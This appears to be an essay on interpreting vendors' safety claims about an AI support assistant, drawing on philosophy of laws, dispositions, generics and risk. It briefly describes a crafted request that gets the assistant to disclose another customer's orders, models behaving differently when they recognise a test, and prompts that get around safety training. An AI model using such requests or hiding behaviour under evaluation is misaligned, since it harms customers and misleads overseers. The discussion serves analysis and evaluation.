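A more ordinary version of the problem affects benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of a capability only if we have a theory of what that capability is. Each benchmark question usually has a single wording, so a high score could mean that the model can solve problems of this kind, or only that it can solve them when they are worded this way.

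Most evaluators average the scores on all the questions. In doing so they implicitly use classical test theory, which treats a score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε. The errors cancel out over enough questions. Jo and Wilson say that a more realistic formula for an AI model would be

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ,

where i is the question, and s, r and g are shifts caused by its wording, the software settings and the context. These shifts are systematic, so they need not cancel out. If the vendor tests the assistant with a thousand polite, correctly spelled questions, a thousand more of the same will not reveal how it responds to an angry customer who can't spell.

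### Which conditions do the work?

One way to separate lawlike generalisations from accidental ones is to ask whether they would still hold if circumstances changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes several theories that do this. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock ask whether a generalisation would still hold under interventions. An intervention on a variable changes it directly and affects other variables only through that change.

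To find out whether the type of access affects leaks, an engineer has to change the access and leave everything else alone. Comparing existing customers is no substitute for this intervention. Suppose most shops with read-only access are small and never merge accounts, while most shops with full access are large retailers that do. The read-only shops will have fewer leaks even if the type of access makes no difference.

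There is good reason to suspect that read-only access doesn't prevent the assistant from disclosing orders. It stops the assistant from changing them, but the assistant only needs to read an order to disclose it. The condition in the vendor's "if" clause may accompany the good behaviour without causing it.

Suppose the model does search by the logged-in customer's number when it handles ordinary requests. An engineer runs 10,000 conversations with a copy of the assistant under each of several conditions. The results might look like this.

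| Conditions | Disclosures in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, separate accounts, read-only access | 0 |
| The same, but with full access | 0 |
| The same as the first, but with new products and unfamiliar wording | 0 |
| The same as the first, but searching by name instead of number | 30 |
| Merged accounts, read-only access | 100 |
| Merged accounts, full access | 100 |

Searching by name causes leaks because some customers share a name. Merged accounts cause leaks because two customers share a number, so the search finds both people's orders and the model occasionally picks the wrong one. The regularity holds because the model searches by number and each number belongs to one customer. Read-only access merely accompanies the regularity, though it may still prevent other harms, such as the assistant changing the delivery address on a stranger's order. The vendor has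 therefore put the wrong condition in this claim.

Woodward and Hitchcock call a generalisation relating two variables invariant if it holds for at least two values of the first variable that interventions could bring about. "All golden spheres are less than a mile across" fails this test, although it is presumably true. Invariance also comes in degrees. A formula for how a plant's growth depends on water and fertiliser can be invariant even if it works only for a certain range of amounts. Similarly, the shop can rely on the assistant when the shop introduces new products, even though the regularity breaks down for merged accounts.

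*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) applies a similar idea to tasks that depend on earlier steps. It defines a model's capability on a task X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)),

which is the probability of success when an experimenter sets A, the information about the earlier steps, to a. The experimenter can supply the correct results of those steps, supply false ones or leave the model to work unaided. If the model fails unaided but succeeds when given the correct results, the problem probably lies in the earlier steps. A single score from unaided tests could not show this.

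Marc Lange thinks that holding for two values is too weak a requirement to separate laws from accidents. He calls a set of statements stable if its members are all true and would all remain true under any supposition consistent with them. (The set must also include everything that follows logically from its members, and the suppositions can't be about laws.) Lange holds that the laws of physics form a stable set.

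If we add the accidental truth "all the fruit in my basket is red" to the laws of physics, the set is no longer stable. Suppose it is also true that I want to put a green fruit in the basket. The supposition that at least one of these two truths is false is consistent with the enlarged set, but we have no particular reason to think that all the fruit would still be red if it held.

Lange allows other sciences to have laws that are stable only for their own purposes. Biologists who study islands have proposed that the number of species S on an island increases with its area A by the formula S = cAᶻ, where c and z depend on the type of species and the group of islands. The formula would fail for chickens crowded together on farms, but these biologists don't study farms. Similarly, economists can ignore how a giant comet would affect prices because such comets rarely arrive.

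This is a helpful way to think about the assistant, but the argument from rarity is weaker for the crafted request than for comets, because a fraudster will keep trying different requests until one works.

### Regularities that depend on an arrangement

Nancy Cartwright argues that we usually find regular behaviour only where a stable arrangement of parts, shielded from interference, produces it. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine ("nomological" means "relating to laws"). A pendulum clock, for example, keeps time because of how its weight, gears and pendulum are arranged, and because it has a case that keeps out draughts and a steady floor to stand on. The same clock keeps time badly on a rolling ship, although the laws of physics haven't changed.

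The assistant's good record comes from a machine of this sort, made up of the login system, the model's habit of searching by customer number, and a database with one customer per number. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that some tendencies belong only to a whole system. A battery, a wire and a socket together are disposed to light a bulb. If any part is missing, the bulb won't light, so only the whole set has that disposition. In the same way, the model by itself is not disposed to keep customers' data apart. If another shop connects the same model to a database and has it search by name, that shop has built a different machine and can't rely on the first shop's record.

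The shop's machine also has a gap in its shielding, because the model chooses which number to search for. The crafted request works by getting the model to search for someone else's number. If the database accepted only the logged-in customer's number, the wording of the request would make no difference.

Engineers usually find out what a part does by testing it with other influences removed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cartwright argued in 1989 that the result of such a test applies when other influences are present only if the part has a capacity that stays the same across situations. John Earman and John Roberts object that knowing about a tendency doesn't explain what actually happens, because other tendencies may overpower it. Physicists can answer that they have a rule for adding forces. Nobody has a comparable rule for how a model's tendency to satisfy a persistent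 customer combines with its tendency to protect other people's data. Testing the two tendencies separately is therefore a poor substitute for testing them together.

### Finks and masks

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and the assistant can likewise be disposed to disclose data without ever having done so. The simplest definition of a disposition uses a conditional. Barack and Jaegle discuss David Lewis's statement of this "simple conditional analysis", which says that a thing is disposed at a time to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s at that time. If this is right, we can find out whether the assistant is disposed to disclose data by sending it the relevant request.

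C. B. Martin's counterexample is a wire attached to a device he called an electro-fink. The wire can conduct electricity, but the device makes it dead whenever somebody connects it to a battery. The wire has the disposition to conduct, yet it would not conduct if connected, because connecting it removes the disposition. A fink can also work the other way round, making a dead wire live whenever somebody connects it. In that case the conditional is true even though the wire lacks the disposition.

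Suppose the shop installs a monitor that recognises the crafted request and disconnects the assistant from the order database before it can reply. Until the request arrives, the assistant is disposed to disclose data in response to it. Yet the conditional "if somebody sent the crafted request, nothing would leak" is true, because the monitor is a fink, something that removes a disposition when its trigger occurs. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be a real example of a fink, since the test could remove the tendency that the tester wants to measure.

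The other standard counterexample is Alexander Bird's antidotes, also called masks. A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its display. A poison is still disposed to kill even if the person who swallows it also takes the antidote. For the assistant, a mask might be a filter that deletes any reply containing another customer's address. The model still writes the address, but the customer doesn't see it.

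The shop can learn more from this filter than from the monitor that disconnects the database. If the shop logs the replies the filter deletes, it can count how often the model would have disclosed something. The monitor acts before the model replies, so its log contains only suspicious requests, and the shop can't tell which of them would have worked.

With either protection in place, the vendor can truthfully say that the installed product would not disclose data in response to the crafted request, but it can't say this about the model alone. If a shop switches off the filter to make the assistant faster, the assistant may disclose the data. The claim should therefore list the protections among its conditions. Philosophers have tried to repair the conditional analysis in a similar way, by adding "provided that nothing interferes". It is difficult to specify what counts as interference without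 just listing whatever turns out to stop the response.

### What a model can do

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) uses a conditional to analyse what a model can do. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried.

A pattern of behaviour must be reliable to count as lawlike, because any model can succeed by luck. A hypothetical model called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of giving the right answer to any question, but hardly anyone would say that it can do arithmetic.

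Reliable success isn't enough to make a pattern of behaviour lawlike either. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer of 57 is correct, but it is following the instruction rather than adding. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that simple shortcuts could largely explain its scores, such as answering "yes" when the two sentences shared enough words. BERT did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

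This is why the definition mentions trying. In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model "tries" to do something if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing that thing. The word doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a two-part test: the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. If the model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the request as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model that prints 57 on request fails the first part. The test is another use of interventions, and Harding and Sharadin cite Woodward to support judging explanations by what they predict in changed circumstances.

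Under their full definition, a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Background conditions include the style of prompt and the method of choosing tokens. To test for a capability, an evaluator gives the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs in which the model wasn't trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under even one set of conditions, it has the capability. The evaluator should be cautious if only a few outputs are left.

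Other researchers leave out the "if it tried" condition. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test cases, and treats a single failure as a possible accident. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance above a baseline over a range of questions and prompts. These definitions suit people trying to improve a model's scores. But if a model refuses every request for instructions on making a weapon, an evaluator who looks only at its performance might conclude that it can't produce them.

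Harding and Sharadin distinguish these possibilities. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's preferences between its answers, mostly changes how often the model tries to do harmful things and usually leaves its ability to do them intact. The evidence for this includes that a little further training can undo the effect and that cleverly written prompts can get around it. They treat a perfect content filter as a mask. The model keeps its general ability, but the combination of model and filter lacks it.

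Harding and Sharadin also discuss a difficult case for their account, in which training works so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try to produce hate speech. We would probably say that the model had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. They suggest that, if necessary, they could also require a practically available action that would lead to the result, with availability measured by how likely the model is to perform that action. This seems a sensible amendment for safety purposes, but it makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do.

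### What a model tends to do

A propensity is a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) proposes measuring propensities separately from capabilities, because more of a capability helps with a task, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

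For each question they therefore define an "ideal band" of the propensity, with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. If θ is the strength of the model's propensity, its probability of success is

P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a controls how sharply the probability falls at the limits and A adjusts the height of the curve. The first σ is small if θ is far below the band, and the second is small if it is far above. After the adjustments, the probability is 1 in the middle of the band and about 0.5 at its limits. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes a standard one for capabilities.

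The shop's assistant also needs to keep its willingness to share information within a certain range. If it is too willing, it discloses strangers' orders, and if it is too reluctant, it won't tell a customer about her own.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models for four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to give opinions on things they don't know about. They used system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, to push each model toward or away from each propensity. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured value closely followed the prompt, with a correlation of at least 0.9. A measured propensity therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a vendor who measures one should not assume that it will stay the same after a shop using the model writes its own instructions.

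They then checked whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On questions that were sometimes unanswerable, predictors that used capabilities alone averaged between 0.670 and 0.686, depending on how they prompted the models. Adding the readiness to pronounce raised these averages by 0.016 to 0.019.

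The researchers repeated the comparison, with three of the propensities, on six benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind. The average gain was a statistically significant 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not seen in training. When the predictor had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Both gains are small, and none of the four propensities is a tendency to deceive people or leak data. But the gain was larger on unfamiliar benchmarks, where we would expect a lawlike regularity to be most useful.

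### "Cannot" and "will not"

Evidence that refutes a claim about what a system cannot do may not refute a claim about what it will not do. On Harding and Sharadin's account, "the model cannot disclose another customer's data" means that there are no background conditions in which the model would reliably do so if it tried. A single prompt that reliably gets the model to disclose the data refutes this, even if no customer would ever write it. "The assistant will not disclose another customer's data" is about the conditions in which the shop uses the assistant. If the vendor means that disclosure is rare in customers' conversations, a prompt that only a researcher would think of does not refute the claim.

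"Cannot" is not always the stronger claim, because it can be true of a system that occasionally succeeds. UNIFORM cannot add, but it will occasionally print the right sum. Similarly, a model that "cannot" disclose data might still occasionally print a stranger's address. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for some harmful capabilities we may care about even a single success, and that the standard of reliability should depend on the capability. A vendor who writes "cannot" should therefore say whether isolated successes count.

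The two claims also need different evidence. A low score is poor evidence for "cannot" if the model may not have tried, so evaluators need to try many prompts, and perhaps some extra training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. Harding and Sharadin regard success after a small amount of extra training as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. For "will not", evaluators need to know how often the behaviour occurs with the prompts, filters and customers the system will actually have.

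The shop would be best off with a "cannot" claim about the whole system. If its database accepts only the logged-in customer's number, the assistant can't retrieve orders from another account, whatever the model outputs. To know that those orders are safe, the shop needs to check that the database works as intended and that no two customers share a number, but it doesn't need to measure the model's propensities.

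### Guarantees and lawlike regularities compared

A guarantee rules out exceptions within a fixed domain, but it may imply nothing about cases outside it. Suppose a simpler assistant offers a menu of 200 questions, each with a fixed reply. The vendor reads all 200 replies and correctly guarantees that none discloses customer data. The guarantee is useful, but it implies nothing about what would happen if the shop let customers type their own questions. A guarantee can even hold by accident. "Every man in this room is a third son" may be true without implying anything about men outside the room.

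A lawlike regularity may have exceptions and still support conclusions about new cases. The original assistant keeps customers' data separate when it searches by number and each number belongs to one customer. It sometimes fails to do this when customers have merged accounts, so the regularity doesn't guarantee separation in all the shop's conversations. But the shop has good reason to expect the regularity to hold for products it doesn't sell yet.

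An exception also has different consequences in the two cases. If one of the 200 replies contains a customer's address, the guarantee is false. If the original assistant discloses data in an ordinary conversation, the shop should check whether one of the conditions failed. If one did, for example because two customers had the same number by mistake, the regularity may still hold everywhere else. If all the conditions were in place, the shop was wrong about what produced the regularity and has lost its reason for relying on it.

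If the shop introduces the shared family login, the guarantee about the 200 replies is still true, but it doesn't cover a daughter who asks about her father's order. The regularity helps here because father and daughter would share a customer number, as people with merged accounts do. Before the first family signs up, the shop can therefore tell that there will probably be leaks.

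## Claims that tolerate exceptions, and how people read them

Once a vendor knows about merged accounts, it can't honestly claim that its assistant never leaks. It could instead write, "Other things being equal, the assistant keeps customers' orders apart." Scientists hedge many generalisations this way, often with the Latin phrase *ceteris paribus*. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) gives the example from economics that when demand for a product rises and supply stays constant, its price rises. The price may not rise if sellers haven't noticed the extra demand, or if a natural disaster disrupts the market. Economists rely on the generalisation despite these exceptions.

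### "Unless something interferes"

"Other things being equal" can mean that everything else stays the same, or that nothing gets in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this distinction from Gerhard Schurz, who calls the first kind of claim comparative and the second exclusive. "Other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to crash" is comparative. Researchers can test a comparative claim without knowing what the other things are, because assigning cases to two groups at random spreads the unknown factors evenly between them, apart from chance differences. If the vendor switches its filter on for a random half of conversations and finds fewer leaks in that half, it has good evidence that the filter reduces leaks among customers like these, though it hasn't shown that leaks are rare when the filter is on.

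The claim that the assistant keeps orders apart is exclusive, since it means that the assistant does so if nothing interferes. Marc Lange described the problem with such claims in 1993. Suppose the vendor tries to list everything that could interfere, and includes merged accounts, searches by name and the crafted request. If an order then leaks because a customer forgot to log out of a library computer, the completed claim is false. Suppose the vendor instead leaves the clause open and counts anything that leads to a leak as interference. The claim is then true of any assistant, even one that leaks every day.

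Sometimes a speaker who says "other things being equal" could list every exception but hasn't. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) call such clauses "lazy", and they are harmless. For example, the vendor of the assistant with 200 fixed replies might say that it keeps data private "other things being equal" and mean "unless somebody edits the replies", which the vendor can write out on request. "Birds can fly" is a different kind of claim, because no finite list covers everything that could keep a bird from flying, such as a broken wing, oil on its feathers or a cage. A claim about an assistant that accepts any text a customer types is more like this second kind.

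### Hempel's provisos

Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, discusses a related difficulty in applying theories. If you break a bar magnet in two and hang the pieces close together on long threads, the theory of magnetism leads you to expect them to swing into a straight line. They won't if there is another strong magnet nearby or a draught in the room. The theory does not rule out draughts, so anyone who makes the prediction also has to assume that nothing else is affecting the pieces, an assumption Hempel calls a proviso.

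Somebody has to check a proviso each time the theory is used. The vendor may have excellent evidence that the assistant keeps orders apart when each number belongs to one customer. But testing at the vendor's office can't establish whether that condition holds at a given shop, because it depends on the shop's records.

Hempel objects to replacing the proviso with a probability, such as a 95% chance that the pieces will line up, because theories of magnetism don't cover how often people leave windows open and so contain no such figure. Similarly, the vendor can measure how often the assistant leaks in conversations about merged accounts, but not how many of those conversations a given shop will have.

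Earman and Roberts argue that later philosophers often misread Hempel as having shown that even the laws of physics hold only "other things being equal". In Newton's law f = ma, f is the *total* force on a body. An astronomer can therefore state the whole proviso for a planet in one line, that the total force equals the gravitational force from the other bodies under consideration. This excludes magnetism, friction and influences nobody has thought of.

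Total force combines all the forces on an object, but nobody has a similar measure that combines all the ways a request's wording might mislead an AI model. Such a measure would be very useful. The shop's closest substitute is a database that accepts only the logged-in customer's number, since that one condition also covers misleading requests nobody has invented yet.

### An explanation for every exception

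Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that an open-ended clause such as "other things being equal" is acceptable if the speaker can account for each exception after it happens. They compare the clause to a cheque, because someone who says "other things being equal, As are Bs" promises that some independent factor will explain any A that is not a B. The factor is independent if it also explains something other than the failure, which stops the speaker from inventing an excuse each time.

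The leaks from merged accounts seem to pass this test. When the assistant shows a customer someone else's order, the shop can point out that the two people share a number. The shared number also explains why a search brings up both people's orders, even in conversations where nothing leaks. The explanation "the assistant was having a bad day" would fail, because the leak would be the only evidence for it.

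However, all hundred conversations contain the shared number, and only one of them leaks. If the software picks words at random, perhaps nothing explains why it was that one. Schurz has shown that Pietroski and Rey's conditions presuppose that every exception has a deterministic cause, and an exception may not have one if the model samples its output at random.

The conditions also allow plainly bad claims. Earman and Roberts give the example "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other facts about the sphere, such as how it responds to heat. So the claim passes, although being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. By the same reasoning, "other things being equal, an assistant with a blue logo keeps orders apart" would pass at any shop that can explain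 its assistant's leaks.

The vendor's original claim has this defect, because read-only access made no difference to the leaks. The vendor could blame each leak on the shared number and still credit read-only access for every conversation without a leak. Earman and Roberts conclude that the condition in such a law has to be *relevant* to the result, and doubt that anyone can define relevance without already relying on the idea of a law. An engineer can still test for relevance without a definition, by changing the condition and checking whether the result changes.

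Lange replies to the dilemma that people can understand an open-ended clause without a complete list of exceptions. His example in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* is the generalisation that non-aristocrats did not become officers in the eighteenth-century British navy unless they had an aristocratic patron, had committed fraud, had shown exceptional gallantry "or something like that". A reader who knows the period can tell roughly what else would count. Lange contrasts such clauses with mere excuses, like those of a runner who claims she can run a four-minute mile and adds a new exception after each failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". It eventually becomes clear that she never committed herself to anything.

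Earman and Roberts object that astrologers also claim a trained sense of when their rules apply, and that a whole profession could quietly change what it counts as interference as the results come in. This worry seems more serious for AI systems than for economics. Economists have argued about prices for centuries and have some shared sense of what disturbs a market. A shop and a vendor discussing a six-month-old AI product have no such tradition, and the vendor wants to make a sale.

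Schurz prefers to replace "other things being equal" with "normally", explained as a high objective probability. On this reading, the vendor's claim is true because 99,999 in 100,000 conversations end without a leak, and a run of bad results could refute it. But the claim is then about a rate, so it no longer matters whether anyone thinks of merged accounts as normal.

An exclusive claim also may not describe any real case. Lipton's *All Else Being Equal* (1999) points out that planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, but no planet moves in one, because the other planets pull on it. If every shop has a few duplicate numbers or shared logins, the claim about what the assistant does when nothing interferes describes a shop that doesn't exist. The idealisation is useful to astronomers because they can calculate how far each planet departs from its ellipse, but the vendor can't calculate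 how far the assistant will depart from the claim in a shop it has never seen.

Earman, Roberts and Smith think that in scientific writing "other things being equal" merely points to "more respectable claims", which the writer could state instead. This fits the vendor's case fairly well, because the vendor could state two such claims, one about searching by number and one about the 1-in-100 leak rate for merged accounts. A buyer can ask for both.

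### "Birds fly"

Vendors seldom print "other things being equal" on a website. They are more likely to print "Our assistant protects customer data", with no hedge and no quantity. Linguists call a general statement of this form a generic. "Birds fly" is the standard example. Drewery (1998), in *Generics, Laws and Context*, lists three properties that people attribute to generics. They tolerate exceptions, they support claims about cases that haven't occurred, and they mean roughly the same as sentences with "usually" or "typically". (A sentence about what one thing regularly does, like "John smokes", is strictly a habitual, but many linguists treat habituals as generics too.)

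Reading a claim that tolerates exceptions as if it said "usually" is a poor way to interpret it. Valtonen's *Rearticulated Psychological View of Generics and Worldly Truthmakers* collects sentences whose apparent truth depends little on how many cases fit them.

| Sentence | Share of cases that fit | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks lay eggs | About half | True |
| Ducks are female | About half | False |
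| Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | Less than 1% | True |
| Bees are sterile | More than 90% | False |

Ariel Cohen tries to explain these judgements with probabilities. On his account, "Ks are F" is true if

P(F | K and Alt(F)) > 0.5,

where Alt(F) restricts attention to Ks that have F or one of its alternatives. The alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of producing young. Only ducks that produce young count, and nearly all of those lay eggs. For "ducks are female" the alternatives are the two sexes, so every duck counts and only about half are female. Cohen adds that the probability must stay high within each relevant subgroup. This deals with the bees, because queens are fertile.

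None of this explains the sentence about mosquitoes. Cohen offers a second, relative reading for it, on which the sentence is true if a mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than an insect of another kind. This reading is easy to satisfy. If ducks were slightly more likely than other birds to have lost a leg, "ducks have one leg" would be true on it, but hardly anyone would accept that sentence.

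Bernhard Nickel appeals to normality instead. He holds that "Ks are F" is true if, for some way of being a normal K in the relevant respect, all Ks that are normal in that way are F. There can be several such ways. "Elephants live in Africa and Asia" is true although no elephant lives in both, because living in either is normal for an elephant. On this account, a generic can be true even when only a minority of the kind has the trait, and a trait can be common without being normal.

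The mosquito example is also a problem for theories based on normality, because mosquitoes are not normally infected. *More Truths about Generic Truth* defends one such theory. It concedes that the sentence about the virus may be true even if very few normal mosquitoes carry it, but argues that the theory can account for this.

Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that these low-rate examples all involve danger. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" and "sharks attack swimmers" although very few mosquitoes or sharks do so. On her account, generics express a basic way of generalising that people have from early childhood and that doesn't involve keeping track of numbers. A few cases are enough for people to accept a generic about a trait they would want to be warned about, provided that the other members of the kind are disposed to have the trait too. Philosophers disagree about whether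 such sentences are true or people are merely inclined to say so, but the inclination matters to someone reading a safety claim either way.

### "Protects customer data" and "leaks customer data"

Suppose a newspaper learns of the ten customers a year who see a stranger's order and prints the headline "Shop's assistant leaks customer data". The vendor's website still has the sentence "Our assistant protects customer data". Most readers would assume one of the two statements is wrong.

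On Cohen's account, the vendor's sentence is true because the probability that a conversation keeps data private is far above one half, both overall (0.99999) and for merged accounts (0.99). The headline is false on the ordinary reading. On the relative reading, it is true if other shops have a plain order-lookup page that never leaks, because this assistant is then more likely to leak than the alternatives. If the other shops use assistants that leak more often, the headline is false on that reading too.

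Nickel's account also supports the vendor's claim, since the assistant protects data when it works normally. The headline is harder to support on this account. Even among conversations about merged accounts, 99 out of 100 don't leak, so it would be strange to call leaking a normal outcome. Leslie's account supports the headline more easily than the vendor's claim, because leaks are harmful, a few have happened, and every copy of the assistant would be prone to them at a shop with merged accounts. "The assistant leaks customer data" sounds true even if it happens in one conversation in 100,000, while "the assistant uses semicolons" would sound false at that rate.

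Both sentences can therefore sound true of the same system and records, and quoting the first doesn't refute the second. Replacing either sentence with a figure would end most of the dispute, because the vendor and the newspaper both know about the ten leaks and disagree about which general statement is justified given those leaks.

### Three accounts of what makes a risk high

Adding up the leaks may not fully settle the dispute, because people also disagree about what makes a risk high. Philip Ebert, Martin Smith and Ian Durbach compare three views in *Varieties of Risk* (2020). On the usual, probabilistic view, a risk is high if the bad event is likely given the evidence. For merged accounts, that probability is again 1 in 100 for a customer who asks about one, and 1 in 100,000 for a conversation that the shop knows nothing else about.

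Duncan Pritchard argues for a modal account of risk, in which a risk is high if little about the world would have to change for the bad event to happen. He compares two bombs with the same tiny probability of going off. The first explodes if a particular set of numbers comes up in the lottery, and the second only if several outlandish things all happen, including the weakest horse in a big race winning by a huge distance. Many people feel that the first bomb is more dangerous, and Pritchard thinks this is because a few lottery balls falling differently would set it off.

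The shop's risk from merged accounts is high on the modal account, which measures closeness much as Lewis's theory of conditionals does. Customers have about three of these conversations a day, and in each one a different random choice of words alone could have revealed a stranger's order. At the second shop, which has never merged accounts, the same leak is a remote possibility because the owner would first have to change her policy.

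The third account, based on normality, counts a risk as high if the bad event would not be particularly abnormal. An event is abnormal to the extent that it would call for a special explanation. If the assistant disclosed a stranger's order in an ordinary conversation, the engineers would want to know what had gone wrong. A leak from a merged account would surprise them much less, since they already know how it happens. So merged accounts also present a fairly high risk by this standard, despite the low overall rate of leaks.

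Both alternatives to probability can treat extremely improbable outputs from a language model as serious risks. In the earlier example, a run of words with a chance of perhaps 1 in 10³⁰ reveals someone's order in an ordinary conversation. The modal account would treat this as a serious risk because very little would have to change for it to happen. The computer would only have to draw different random numbers. The normality account might do the same, because the output may need no more special explanation than a particular lottery ticket's winning. No sensible shop owner would consider this a serious risk, so probability gives a much better answer here.

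The other two interpretations are more useful than an average rate for questions about responsibility. For example, someone whose merged account leaked would want to know whether the shop could have foreseen it. A vendor that describes the risk as "low" could mean any of the three, but for merged accounts the risk is low under only one of them.

### What readers take from a generic

*Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman, 2010) reports four experiments on how people read generic statements, which are sentences like "our assistant protects customer data". The statements in the experiments were about invented animals. Some participants were told, for instance, that 30% of "lorches" had purple feathers, and were asked whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. The percentages ranged from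 10% to 90%. Other participants were told only that "lorches have purple feathers" and were asked what percentage of lorches had them.

People often accepted the generic "lorches have purple feathers" even when the share of lorches with purple feathers was 10% or 30%. But people who were given the generic first took it to mean that nearly all lorches had purple feathers. People also accepted generics more readily when the trait was dangerous or distinctive, as expected from Leslie's account.

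This asymmetry makes generics an unreliable way to pass on a finding. Suppose an evaluator sees a model refuse 70% of harmful requests and writes "the model refuses harmful requests". The evaluator considers the sentence true, and most people who had seen the figure might agree, but a reader who hasn't seen it may conclude that the model refuses almost every time. The experiments used made-up animals that participants knew nothing else about, so the effect could be smaller for a reader who already knows that software has bugs.

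In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) analysed 432 people's responses to real research findings. Of these people, 192 were laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 had a graduate or professional degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 100 sets of responses from two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions. Six were generics, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six had a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Different participants saw the same conclusion in different forms, so the researchers could separate the effect of wording from that of content.

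Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to do something with it, such as share it. On how widely conclusions applied, they rated past-tense ones 0.36 points lower than generics and hedged ones 0.30 points lower. The past tense raised credibility by only 0.05 points, while hedging lowered it by 0.14. A vendor that writes "in our tests, the assistant kept customers' data private" might therefore lose little by using the past tense.

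Ratings also differed between groups. The table shows how far each group's average was above or below that of laypeople, after adjusting for the wording.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likelihood of using or sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | No clear difference |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
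| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

When a generic was changed to the past tense, psychologists and biomedical researchers lowered their ratings of how widely it applied by more than laypeople did. If these experts had already been adding the usual qualifications silently, seeing them in writing should have made little difference. Peters and colleagues conclude that these experts notice how broad a generic is and distrust it. Engineers who write "the assistant protects customer data" may be expecting too much if they rely on even their colleagues to fill in the exceptions.

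The experts' caution seems to come from knowing the field, since people with advanced degrees in other subjects did not differ clearly from laypeople in how widely they thought generics applied. The buyer of a support assistant is likely to lack that knowledge, so even an executive with a doctorate in chemistry may read a vendor's safety claim as trustingly as anyone else.

When asked how they would report a statistically significant finding of medium size, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. A chatbot asked to summarise a long safety report may therefore drop the words that limited the report's claims. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, tested language models on a dataset of about 17,000 generics and found that the models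 also overgeneralised and sometimes had trouble reasoning about exceptions.

These differences call for caution, because most of the gaps between human groups are less than half a point on a five-point scale, and none of the 18 conclusions was about software. The two language models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. A model's high rating could sometimes be right, since DeepSeek often justified its answers by citing other research that supported the finding. Peters and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with laypeople that found no difference between generics and the past tense in how widely people took a finding to apply, so changing the tense may not be enough to make a buyer think about merged accounts.

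### When a safety claim is an advertisement

Consumer-protection law also deals with sentences that people read in more than one way. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that affects their decisions. Its 1983 policy statement on deception adds that if reasonable consumers read a seller's claim in two ways and one reading is false, the seller is liable for the false reading. A vendor accused of misleading its customers therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its sentence is true as a generic. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

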